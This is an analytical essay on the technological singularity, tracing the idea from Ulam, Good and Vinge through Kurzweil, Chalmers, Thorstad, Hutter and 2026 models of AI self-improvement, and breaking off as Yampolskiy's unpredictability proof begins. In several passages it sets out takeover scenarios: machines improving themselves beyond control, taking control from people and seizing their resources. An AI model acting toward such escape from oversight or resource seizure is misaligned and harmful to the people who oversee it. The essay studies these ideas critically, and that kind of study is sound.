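# The singularity argument and the fear of unpredictable superintelligence

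## What "the singularity" means and where the idea came from

The technological singularity is a predicted break in human history caused by greater-than-human intelligence. Most writers on the subject expect that intelligence to come from computers, though some expect it from people who connect their brains to machines. Believers usually argue that an intelligence greater than ours could design an even better one, and that nobody today can say what the world would look like afterwards. The word has appeared in print in this context for nearly seventy years. Its meaning has changed more than once, which is a large part of why people who argue about the singularity so often misunderstand each other.

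A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly all intellectual work. A chess program does not qualify because it is better than people only at chess. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. The second part of this definition includes a future in which people lived well but depended on machines and had no say in what happened next.

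### From von Neumann to Good

The word "singularity" entered print in this sense in an obituary of John von Neumann, a mathematician who worked on quantum theory, game theory and early computing. His friend Stanislaw Ulam wrote it for the American Mathematical Society after von Neumann died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation between them about accelerating technology and changes in the way people live. These seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form.

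That single sentence appears beside a remark about von Neumann's worry that people might one day stop valuing abstract science, and neither mentions thinking machines. It is also a paraphrase from an article written in haste. In a December letter to Robert Oppenheimer, Ulam (1957) described his draft as hasty and still uncorrected. The sentence is therefore weak support for crediting von Neumann with a forecast. The phrase "essential singularity" comes from complex analysis, where it means a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, so that it approaches no limit. Both men would have known this definition, but Ulam's sentence does not show whether they meant anything so exact.

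The idea of machines overtaking people has separate origins. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, quotes Alan Turing in 1951 as expecting that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should at some stage expect them to take control. Irving John Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on German codes during the war, explained how this could happen, first in 1959 and more fully in 1965. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention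 people need ever make.

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) begins with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good did not predict disaster at this stage. He expected his own theory of the brain to explain part of the first machine's behaviour. Machines would design the later ones, and he did not think he could guess what principles they would use. This is an early and fairly modest version of the idea that people cannot foresee what superintelligence will do, because it treats the first generation as partly intelligible and later ones as harder to understand.

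The filmmaker James Barrat, who wrote a book on the subject, notes that people who quote Good's famous definition tend to leave out the sentence about survival and the proviso that the machine must be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. According to Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Good never used the word "singularity" for this idea. Barrat also found a 1998 biographical note in which Good, by then in his eighties, wrote that "survival" in his opening sentence should perhaps read "extinction", because international competition would keep people from stopping the machines.

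### Vinge's thirty years and Kurzweil's 2045

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, connected the word "singularity" to the mechanism. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a January 1983 opinion piece in the magazine *Omni* as his first attempt to do this in print. The statement people usually cite came ten years later, at a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre and the Ohio Aerospace Institute.

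Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, opened with the forecast that within thirty years people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence, and that "the human era will be ended" shortly after. He saw four ways of getting there:

- computers that "wake up" with superhuman intelligence;
- large computer networks that do so together with their users;
- links between people and computers so close that the user counts as superhuman;
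- biological improvement of the human brain.

All the routes except the biological one depend heavily on computer hardware, which had improved along a remarkably steady curve for decades. Vinge based his predicted date largely on that trend.

Vinge argued by analogy that the human era would end. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection allows. People can model the world in their heads and ask what would happen if they did this or that, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations at far higher speeds would open a period as different from the human past as people are from the lower animals. Vinge called this event a singularity because it is a point at which our models must be discarded and "a new reality rules". He quoted Ulam's sentence but commented that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind. Vinge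 considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity.

The essay's best-known image is "an opaque wall across the future", which Vinge used to describe what his fellow writers of "hard" science fiction were facing. These writers try to work out in detail what technology might do. They had once been able to set their fantasies millions of years ahead, but he reported that their most careful extrapolations now ran into the unknowable, and soon. Vinge offered their difficulty as an early sign of what was coming, though the failure of one group of writers to imagine the future doesn't prove that prediction is impossible. He also distinguished "weak superhumanity", a mind like ours that runs very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a different kind. A dog's mind running at very high speed, he suggested, might live through a thousand years of a dog's life without reaching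 one human insight. Vinge didn't treat the wall as completely opaque, since he said that thinking about strong superhumanity would give us our best guesses about the world after the singularity.

He named the physical extinction of the human race as one possible outcome and thought it might not be the most frightening one. He also doubted that anyone could stop the work. He thought the economic and military advantages of automation were so great that a country that banned the work would only ensure that someone else got there first.

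The other famous date is 2045, which the inventor Ray Kurzweil proposed in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* summarises his reasoning. Kurzweil estimated that by the mid-2040s, the computing capacity produced each year would be a billion times more powerful than all of today's human intelligence. He ruled out the early 2030s because the expansion of intelligence would not yet be profound enough. The date therefore depends on how large an expansion he chose to require, and a different threshold would give a different year.

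Kurzweil also means a different event from Vinge's first route. *The Singularity is Nearer*, his 2024 sequel, keeps the date and describes the singularity as people merging with AI, through layers of virtual neurons in the cloud that extend their own brains. He uses the word as a metaphor for our inability to comprehend such a radical change with our current intelligence. But he says people will enhance their minds quickly enough to adapt, so the future would be incomprehensible only to those who don't.

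Vinge's thirty-year forecast period ended in March 2023. By then, the hardware trend he relied on had largely continued. Kurzweil calculated that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing, after inflation, as it had when his 2005 book came out. Programs had beaten the best players at Go and *Jeopardy!*, passed bar examinations and written essays, and language models such as GPT-4 could turn plain English instructions into working code. But nobody had built a system that far exceeded the best human minds across nearly all intellectual work, and the human era had not ended. Even Kurzweil, a leading proponent of the idea, still did not expect machines to pass the human level until the end of the decade.

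How badly Vinge's forecast missed depends on which version of it is used. In his abstract, he predicts only that the "means" to create superhuman intelligence will exist within thirty years, and a defender might say that they more or less did by 2023. In the body of the essay, he says he believes that the creation itself will occur within thirty years, and that forecast failed. He knew that enthusiasts had been promising AI in thirty years for thirty years, so he also gave a range, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. That range is still open. Good was further off, since he thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive within the twentieth century.

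### Three senses of the word

By the mid-2000s, "the singularity" referred to several arguments. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about risks from AI, sorted them into three schools in a 2007 post on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog. He gave each school a modest "core claim" and a much bolder "strong claim".

**Accelerating change** is Kurzweil's school. Its core claim is that technological change speeds up because each advance helps produce the next, so people are wrong to expect about as much change in the future as they have seen in the past. Its strong claim is that technological change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when a given technology, including AI, will arrive.

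Yudkowsky filed Vinge under the **event horizon**, a name that comes from the boundary around a black hole past which no outsider can see. Here the core claim is that human brains have produced all progress so far, so that a technology which improves on human brains will make the future different in kind. The strong claim turns on a comparison with Deep Blue, the chess computer. Only a player as strong as Deep Blue could work out where it would move next. By the same reasoning, nobody less intelligent than a superhuman mind could work out what that mind would do. Hence the future after such a mind arrives is absolutely unpredictable. (Vinge, as his guesses about strong superhumanity show, did not hold to this consistently.)

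The idea of an **intelligence explosion** comes from Good, and Yudkowsky counted himself among its advocates. The core claim is that intelligence is the source of technology, so a technology that raises intelligence can lead to further technology that raises it again. The strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and that the process reaches superintelligence before physical limits stop it.

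Yudkowsky's main point was that the core claims support one another while the strong claims tend to conflict. Suppose a forecaster extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to 2099. Once machines become smarter than people along the way, he is trying to predict what minds better than his own will do, which the strong event-horizon claim rules out. The strong form of the intelligence explosion also conflicts with his forecast, because once machines do the research, progress should run at the speed of transistors rather than human neurons, and the smooth curve will give the wrong dates. Kurzweil's forecast has this problem. He has long predicted human-level machines by 2029, so his 2045 date requires the curve to stay predictable for some sixteen years after machines match humans.

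One can accept both accelerating change and the event horizon by forecasting only up to the arrival of superhuman intelligence. Trends then give a rough date for that arrival, but there is no way to predict what the intelligence will do afterward. Vinge's essay comes close to this position. It is coherent, but anyone who adopts it has to give up detailed pictures of the 2040s, hopeful or otherwise.

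Yudkowsky got the history wrong when he credited Vinge with coining the word and called the event horizon its original meaning. Ulam's sentence is about twenty-five years older than anything Vinge published on the subject, and its meaning is closer to accelerating change that ends in a break.

Amnon Eden, of a London think tank called the Sapience Project, looked for what the careful accounts of the singularity have in common. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden 2016) identifies three components. Acceleration is growth at an increasing rate in some quantity. Authors disagree about which quantity, and have proposed machine intelligence, computations per dollar and total economic output. Discontinuity is a turning point in history, whether it takes hours or decades. Superintelligence, in Eden's use, means minds so far above ours that IQ scores would be meaningless.

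The scheme helps show which components a given author accepts. Ulam's sentence includes acceleration and discontinuity but not superintelligence. The physicist Eric Chaisson, one of the critics Eden discusses, accepts acceleration and superintelligence but rejects discontinuity, because on a cosmic scale he sees no reason to rank this step above the earlier appearance of other complex systems. The discontinuity component has a weakness, though. Eden explains it with the image of the event horizon, which combines the claim that history will change course with the claim that nobody can see past the change. The first can be true without the second. A dam burst is abrupt, for example, but engineers can still map the flood in advance.

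Eden also draws a useful distinction between a singularity of machines and a singularity of enhanced people. Writers often describe the first as a catastrophe and usually describe the second as a triumph over disease and ageing. Kurzweil's optimistic forecast for 2045 is about enhanced people, so citing it as the year machines take over misrepresents it.

### The popular version

Accounts for general readers seldom keep these ideas apart, and sometimes Kurzweil doesn't either. Science Focus' *Here's how strange 2050 will be* quotes him as saying that the singularity will come in 2045, that we will then no longer have control of AI, and that we cannot imagine what will happen. Within a few lines, the article also reports his belief that we will merge with the machines, which is a fairly detailed picture of a future he says we cannot imagine.

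Boiled down, the argument that circulates has four steps:

1. Machines will become more intelligent than people.
2. They will then improve themselves, and leave us far behind.
3. Nobody can foresee what follows.
4. So we should be afraid.

Confidence in the opening claim, that machines will surpass us, comes from the idea of accelerating change, and the predicted date usually does too. The claim that machines will improve themselves is Good's intelligence explosion, whose premises need a separate defence. The claim that nobody can foresee what follows is the event horizon idea, generally in its strong form and without the chess comparison meant to support it.

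The popular version draws on all three schools, so it also contains their disagreements. Someone who trusts trend lines enough to date the first step has to explain why they become useless by the third. One answer is that forecasting stops working at the threshold, but the second step is already a prediction about what happens after it, namely that the machines keep getting smarter. If that much is foreseeable, "nobody can foresee what follows" must mean something narrower, perhaps that nobody can predict what the machines would do with their intelligence.

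None of the three schools claims that the outcome will be bad, and the strong event-horizon claim, taken literally, undermines predictions of ruin as much as predictions of paradise. Some of the fear goes back to Vinge's remarks on extinction. Eden attributes a good deal of it to films such as *The Terminator*, which have made "singularity" nearly synonymous with an uprising of hostile robots. In almost all careful accounts, however, malevolent machines are a fantasy, and the danger comes from machines that are indifferent to us. Yudkowsky complained of a fourth meaning, "apocalyptism", which people pick up second-hand, for example from a blog post about a newspaper article, and which amounts to a rumour that some nerds expect something huge.

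The argument needs another premise to get from "nobody can foresee what follows" to "we should be afraid". The premise could be that bad outcomes are likely, but that is a prediction, so it conflicts with the first claim. It could instead be that ignorance about a matter this large is itself a reason for fear, which would have to be true even if nobody could give any probability of harm.

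## The argument that machines will improve themselves beyond human intelligence

Good's intelligence explosion begins with a machine that designs machines better than people do. Since people designed it, it could presumably design something better than itself. This follows fairly directly from his definition of an ultraintelligent machine. For an explosion, each new machine must also be a better designer than its maker, and the improvements must not dwindle away. Good was sure that they wouldn't, but his famous passage contains no argument that the later improvements stay large.

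### From human level to superintelligence

Academic philosophers paid little attention to the idea for decades. David Chalmers, who is best known for his work on consciousness, thought this a shame, and he tried to state the argument so that opponents would have to say which part they rejected. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence. AI is at least as intelligent as an average person. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. AI++, his label for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He then argues as follows:

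1. Before long, there will be AI (the equivalence premise).
2. Soon after AI arrives, there will be AI+ (the extension premise).
3. Soon after AI+ arrives, there will be AI++ (the amplification premise).
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries here and "soon after" means within decades, which is looser than most believers in the singularity would choose. Every line of the argument also includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Some defeaters are situational, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy. Others are motivational, as when people or machines don't want to build a successor or actively prevent others from building one. If machines lack the ability to design better machines, that makes a premise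 false and doesn't count as a defeater. Without this restriction, the argument would show only that superintelligence will come unless something prevents it.

Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely kind. Cadets and staff at West Point agreed in a discussion with him that the American government would not block the research, because a ban would make it more likely that a foreign power got there first. Vinge makes the same point about bans. Still, people who cite the argument to show that superintelligence is inevitable leave out its condition that no defeaters arise, and so ignore the possibility that people decide not to build it.

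He offers two arguments for the equivalence premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour, and that the result would be AI. He measures intelligence by behaviour alone, so it doesn't matter whether the emulation is conscious. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers with foresight should be able to produce it faster. He later gave the second argument a secondary role, after Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out that intelligent observers always find themselves on a planet where intelligence evolved, however unlikely that was, so our own existence tells us little about how hard intelligence is to produce.

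The extension premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that its users can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. He expects machine learning, artificial evolution and direct programming to qualify. Brain emulation doesn't obviously qualify, because a more faithful copy of a brain is still only a copy of that brain. His best argument that machines will reach human-level intelligence, which relies on emulation, therefore does little to show that they will exceed it. Chalmers replies that emulated researchers on fast hardware would speed up the search for an extendible method.

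The amplification premise is the weakest. Good's inference depends on it, and it requires an assumption about how intelligence relates to design ability at every level of intelligence.

### How the gains add up

Chalmers defends amplification by mathematical induction. He starts with the ratio of the first AI+'s intelligence to its designer's. If every system can design a successor that is more intelligent than itself by at least that ratio, enough repetitions will pass any given level of intelligence. If the ratio is 1.1 and superintelligence means a hundredfold increase, 49 generations are enough.

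The proportionality thesis justifies the "every". It holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. A simple calculation shows how much depends on this thesis. Suppose the starting system has intelligence 1 and the first generation gains 10% in each case.

| Rule for later generations | Level after 10 generations | Level after 50 generations | Long run |
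|---|---|---|---|
| Each gain is half the last (10%, 5%, 2.5%...) | 1.21 | 1.21 | Never passes about 1.21 |
| Every gain is 10%, every generation takes two years | 2.6 | 117 | Grows for ever, finite at every date |
| Every gain is 10%, each generation takes half as long as the last, starting from two years | 2.6 | 117 | Infinitely many generations within four years |

If the first generation gains 10% in intelligence and each later gain is half the one before, the system can always build something better, as Good said it could, but it never becomes more than about a fifth more intelligent than it was at the start. If every generation gains 10%, intelligence does explode in the ordinary sense of the word, though at two years a generation it takes a century to reach 117 times its starting level.

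Only the shrinking generations produce a singularity in the mathematician's sense, a point at which a quantity becomes infinite. The generations take 2 years, then 1, then a half, and so on, for a total of 4 years. If *t* is the number of years since the start, the level at the end of each generation is (4 / (4 − *t*)) raised to the power 0.1375, which grows without limit as *t* approaches 4. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) contrasts this kind of growth, using the example 1/(1 − *t*), which has no finite value at *t* = 1, with exponential growth such as 2^*t*, which is finite at every moment. Many people who predict a technological singularity argue only for exponential growth.

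Physics rules out the infinite case. By the fiftieth generation, a machine would have about a tenth of a microsecond to design and build its successor, and light travels about 34 metres in that time. Ten generations later, the time would be so short that light would travel about three centimetres. As Chalmers notes, relativity and quantum mechanics, or even a finite supply of energy, would stop the process before then.

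The argument still leads to an explosion even if nothing real becomes infinite. If no generation can take less than a day, the first ten generations still fit into four years. After that, the system improves by 10% a day and reaches 117 times its starting level about forty days later. To rebut the argument, a critic has to show that the gains shrink, or that a generation can't get anywhere near as short as a day.

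### Objections to the runaway

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 commentaries on the argument, and Chalmers answered them in 2012 in *The Singularity: A Reply*. By his count, about seven commentators were wholehearted sceptics, and only three of those engaged with his premises in detail.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller improvements can approach a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions already require each improvement to be at least a fixed size. That is correct, but it only moves the dispute to the premise that such improvements will always be available. Selmer Bringsjord, a logic and AI researcher, argued that an ordinary computer can never create a machine of a more powerful computational class. The reply to him is stronger, because mice and Einstein may well belong to the same class, which leaves plenty of room for more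 intelligence within it. The economist Robin Hanson thought the conclusion too weak to matter, because rising IQ scores and cultural progress would eventually take humanity to the same point. But a rise of three IQ points a decade comes to 90 points in 300 years, far less than the gap between a person and a mouse.

Chalmers called it "a mild disappointment" that no commentator had concentrated on the proportionality thesis, since he thought the success of his argument might depend largely on it. He did report a parody that tests the thesis. A teacher in one of his audiences imagined a "superteacher" who surpasses all existing teachers. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so the superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody believes this, probably because a teacher who is 10% better does not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching.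 Anyone who accepts Good's version has to explain why machine design is different. One possible reason is that a human pupil's brain has a fixed capacity and a machine's hardware doesn't, but any such reason is an empirical claim that needs evidence.

He also had a fallback argument that doesn't assume proportionality. Even if the best algorithms are only slightly better than ours, fast hardware and large numbers could produce a system that does in one second what the hundreds of geniuses of the Manhattan Project did in five years, and it would be hard to deny that such a system was far beyond human intelligence.

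Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, raised six objections to runaway growth, though he expected machines to exceed human intelligence eventually. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, had made nearly all the same objections a year earlier. Yampolskiy (2017) compared the two lists in *The Singularity May Be Near* and then tried to answer both.

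Two of the six objections do little damage to the argument. Walsh argues that speed isn't intelligence, using Vinge's example of a dog that thinks faster but still can't play chess. Yampolskiy answers that nobody has run the experiment, and that an old Intel 286 processor fails at live speech recognition only because it is too slow. His example assumes that the processor already has the right program, which the dog seems to lack. But Chalmers had already stipulated that extra speed alone doesn't count as extra intelligence, so Walsh's objection applies only to people who expect faster chips alone to produce superintelligence. The objection from computational complexity is that some problems stay unsolvable at any level of intelligence. That is true, but as Yampolskiy says, a system can be superintelligent without solving them.

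Walsh also doubts that human intelligence is a special tipping point. He places it on a spectrum with the intelligence of cockroaches and mice, and sees no reason for runaway improvement to begin at the human level. Yampolskiy replies by appealing to the Church–Turing thesis, on which a person with unlimited time and paper can compute anything a computer can. But a cheap laptop with unlimited memory would have the same universality, and it shows no sign of runaway improvement, so universality can't be what makes human intelligence a tipping point. A better reply is that the tipping point is whatever level allows a system to design its own improvement. That need not be the human level, and nobody knows where it is.

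The objection that intelligence has limits, either physical ones or ones that emerge from its own complexity, depends on where those limits lie. Walsh sees little reason to think they are far above human intelligence. Yampolskiy thinks they may be too remote to matter. He also wonders whether the physical constants might change, but this adds little to his case. Chalmers makes the best argument, that it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop close to the maximum. But this only makes it likely that the gap between human intelligence and the maximum is large, and doesn't show how easy that gap is to cross.

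Walsh's "meta-intelligence" objection is more serious. It holds that being good at a task differs from being good at getting better at it. He wrote in 2016 that deep learning had made computers much better at recognising speech, but that the algorithms had not improved themselves and every improvement had taken hard work by people. Yampolskiy replies that a superintelligence by definition outperforms people in every domain, including AI research. This establishes what a superintelligence could do once it existed, but not that a system only somewhat better than people could become one, and he concedes that the objection is probably the strongest of the six. Walsh's description of the field is out of date, though, because AI systems now do part of the work of improving AI.

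Walsh observes that with diminishing returns, if each improvement is half the size of the last, the system never gets beyond doubling its intelligence. That assumes a first gain of no more than a half, and with a first gain of 10% the ceiling is the far lower one in the table. Yampolskiy points out that shrinking steps can still add up to infinity, as in the harmonic series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on. This is correct, but the growth can be extremely slow. If the gains run 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and continue in that pattern, intelligence grows without limit but takes about 620 generations to double. Matching what steady 10% gains achieve in fifty generations would take around 300 billion billion. An infinite sum is therefore not enough for an explosion, which needs gains that shrink less quickly.

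### Whether anything supports the growth assumptions

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), David Thorstad, a philosopher then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, disputes the point that the commentators of 2012 had left alone. He grants that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. But he denies that anyone has given good reason to expect their intelligence to then grow explosively for long enough to exceed ours by several orders of magnitude.

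He begins by arguing that an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that sustained growth at an accelerating rate is rare. World population grew exponentially or faster for much of the twentieth century, and a well-known 1960 model predicted that it would reach infinity in 2026. In 2019 the United Nations projected that it would instead level off at about 11 billion by 2100.

He then argues that good ideas become harder to find. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Chip makers kept Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014 by spending vastly more on labour and capital, while the productivity of their research fell eighteenfold. Artificial researchers might keep track of a large literature better than people do, but the easy discoveries would be gone for them too.

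Bottlenecks and physical limits also make rapid self-improvement harder. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole process runs at most ten times faster. Mines, power stations and chip factories take time to build. The smallest transistors are already only about ten atoms wide.

Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the quantities it depends on. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power has brought roughly linear gains in performance.

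Thorstad finds that Chalmers offers only one observation in support of proportionality: the small difference in design capacity between Alan Turing and an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad raises two objections, and both seem right. First, one case from the beginning of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries, can't show that returns stay high for dozens of generations. Second, the example conflates intelligence with design ability. Some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still have had no idea how to design a computer.

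Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) contains a more detailed model, in which the rate of growth of intelligence equals the design effort applied to it ("optimization power") divided by the difficulty of improvement ("recalcitrance"). If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and difficulty stays constant, growth is exponential. If difficulty also falls as intelligence rises, growth is hyperbolic, meaning that intelligence reaches infinity in a finite time. On Bostrom's figures, it doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18. He infers the falling difficulty from Moore's law, assuming that effort stayed roughly constant while capacity doubled. Thorstad replies with an estimate that effort rose eighteenfold, which suggests that improvement was getting harder.

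But his argument also has a gap. Falling research productivity slows progress when the number of researchers is fixed. In an intelligence explosion, better AI means more and better researchers, so research effort grows too. Moore's law survived an eighteenfold fall in productivity because companies kept adding researchers and money. Whether AI progress speeds up depends on whether research effort grows faster than productivity falls, and drug approvals can't settle that for AI.

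### What it would mean for intelligence to explode

The dispute assumes that intelligence can be measured, and whether an explosion occurs can depend on the measure chosen. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Marcus Hutter (2012), who works on mathematical theories of intelligence, asks what exactly would explode and starts by separating speed from intelligence. He considers a society of minds that live inside a computer. If the computer speeds up the minds and their surroundings together, the only change the inhabitants notice is that the outside world seems to slow down. Outsiders see activity that becomes too fast to follow and eventually looks like noise. Speed has exploded, but neither group has experienced an explosion of intelligence.

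Chalmers replied that an explosion would be easier to notice than that. The insiders could probably compare themselves with some process that had not sped up, and better algorithms would change how they thought as well as how fast.

Hutter then considers whether intelligence has a ceiling. In a world consisting only of tic-tac-toe, a perfect player would have the maximum possible intelligence, and more computing power wouldn't improve it. Chess has a perfect strategy too, although no feasible computer could find it by searching every line of play. He and Shane Legg had earlier defined intelligence in general as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and scored every possible agent between zero and one. AIXI, a theoretical agent that would need infinite computing power, has the top score, so intelligence measured this way can approach a maximum but can't explode.

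Changing the scale can make measured intelligence explode. If a chess program's intelligence *I* rises steadily towards the maximum of 1, then 1/(1 − *I*) goes to infinity, though the program plays the same games whichever scale is used. Hutter finds the original scale more natural for chess, but he isn't sure about the real world, which is far richer. He doubts that people are anywhere near the maximum, but can't rule it out, and he adds that a tiny advantage could decide who survives among near-perfect competitors.

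Chalmers had seen the problem and proposed avoiding it by replacing "intelligence" with a particular ability that helps to create systems with more of the same ability, such as programming. An explosion in that ability would matter only if other things we care about increased with it. A machine might become extremely good at programming without getting better at science or waging war.

### AI research as a feedback loop

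By 2026 economists had put the proportionality thesis in a form that one can try to measure. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 15 September 2026) models AI progress as a set of feedback loops. In the central loop, better algorithms make AI systems more capable, more capable systems contribute more to research, and that research produces better algorithms. Tom Cunningham, the lead author, works at METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems.

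The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage by which an output rises when an input rises by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities around a loop gives the loop's strength, and adding the strengths of all the loops gives the total. If a 1% improvement in algorithms raises the rate of new discoveries by more than 1%, with the number of human researchers and the supply of chips held fixed, growth accelerates on its own. At exactly 1%, growth is exponential, and below 1% it slows toward zero. Good's inference fails in this last case, and Cunningham and colleagues quote him to make the point that even full automation of AI research need not cause an explosion if ideas get harder to find or some input runs short.

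This approach also avoids the problem of scale. Their measure of capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. Each doubling of training computation adds about 4.5 points, so exponential growth in computation produces linear growth in the score, much as Thorstad would expect. If capability is measured by the exponential of the score instead, it appears to grow exponentially. The strength of the loop is the same on either scale, because it depends on how far improvements in algorithms lead to more research.

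Their rough calculation multiplies three quantities, and the feedback sustains itself only if the product exceeds 1. The first is the return on research effort, which is about 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year. The second is the response of capability to better algorithms, which is about 6.5. The third is how much one extra point of capability raises research productivity, and it would have to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. From the speed-ups that AI engineers report, they estimate that it has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, or about 60% of what is needed. They conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, though it seems to be getting stronger.

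AI can speed up research a good deal without reaching that threshold, and many signs suggest it does. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey in which technical workers put their productivity gain at 1.4 to 2 times, and a figure of roughly 4 times from Anthropic's documentation of its model Claude Mythos Preview. According to another report they cite, engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. These are mostly self-reports, and lines of code are a poor measure of discovery. On benchmarks, models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but they still fail most of the complex debugging problems.

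The 15% threshold is shaky because it depends on the threefold growth in algorithmic efficiency, and the same paper lists an estimate of tenfold a year for the entire process of making a model. Using that figure and keeping the others unchanged lowers the threshold to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold again, and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. Companies publish almost nothing about what they spend on this. The calculation also leaves out the slower loop in which better AI earns money that buys more chips. Probably nobody has shown that a self-sustaining acceleration is under way or can rule one out in the near future.

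Even if an acceleration began, it might not last. AI may be good at improving some parts of the process and not others, so that progress comes in a spurt and then stalls until the other parts improve. Efficiency gains are also limited, since software that already runs at 50% of its possible efficiency can at most become twice as efficient. An acceleration might also stay narrow, which is the modern form of Chalmers's worry about which abilities rise together. Systems could become very good at optimising algorithms, where answers are easy to check, while the abilities that matter to the wider economy improved slowly.

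Experiments in the physical world impose a further delay. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) simulates researchers who differ only in how well they choose which hypothesis to test. A researcher who chose perfectly finished in 9.4 units of time when tests were quick, and in 902 when each test took a hundred times as long. Luuk built the delay into the model, so the result illustrates the point more than it proves it. It also applies better to drugs or new materials than to AI research, much of which is done on computers. But it suggests that a machine could advance quickly in software and still have to wait for its physical experiments.

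### Superintelligence without unpredictability

If the argument is sound and no defeater turns up, there will be systems far more intelligent than people. None of the premises is about what anyone can foresee, and the conclusion is itself a forecast about the world after machines overtake us. Chalmers mentions unpredictable consequences only as part of a loose sense of "singularity" that he sets aside.

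He even makes some predictions about that world. People who value scientific progress have reason to build AI that values it, and those systems have reason to give their successors the same values, so we could expect a good deal of science. Values might fail to pass from one generation to the next, but that would make this prediction wrong without showing that prediction is hopeless. In his reply he also allows that superintelligent systems would probably have philosophical insights that nobody has anticipated. One can consistently expect great discoveries without being able to say what they are.

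Hutter comes closer to deriving incomprehensibility from the explosion itself. He argues that a virtual society would soon run too fast for us to follow, and that it would have reason to compress its information, which would make the information look like random noise to an outsider. Both would keep people from understanding what was going on inside the machines, but Hutter still predicts what the machines would do to the world outside. Whatever goals they start with, he expects those that seek computing resources to spread and the others to die out. He also expects that a society of machines would take resources from people if it expanded outwards.

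His tic-tac-toe world is a counterexample to the claim that superintelligence strictly entails a future nobody can foresee. The perfect player there has the highest intelligence possible, yet a child can foresee that it will never lose. The argument needs the further premise that a mind cannot predict what a more intelligent mind will do, which Yampolskiy has since tried to prove.

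## Whether people could predict what a smarter machine would do

People who call a superintelligence unpredictable may have any of four things in mind. Suppose a company builds such a system and asks it to raise the company's profits. Outsiders might then fail to foresee:

- its actions, meaning the particular steps it takes, such as what it buys, whom it writes to and in what order;
- its goals, meaning what it is really trying to bring about, which may or may not be higher profits;
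- the outcome, meaning whether profits rise and what else changes along the way;
- the state of society afterwards, once many such systems are at work and governments, rivals and workers have responded.

Action prediction means foreseeing the steps, while outcome prediction means foreseeing the result without knowing the steps. People predict outcomes this way all the time. A taxi passenger can be fairly sure of reaching the hotel without knowing which streets the driver will choose. The event-horizon claim is about predicting society, but the usual argument for it is about predicting actions.

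That argument began as a writer's problem. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article about reasoning on minds smarter than one's own, opens with Vinge recalling his attempt to write something like a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it, writing, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." A novelist can write that such a character won without having the character's ideas, but needs those ideas to write what the character says and does.

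### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, tried to turn the writer's problem into a theorem. He set out to prove that people cannot "precisely and consistently" predict which specific actions a superintelligence will take to achieve its objectives, even if they know its final goals. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
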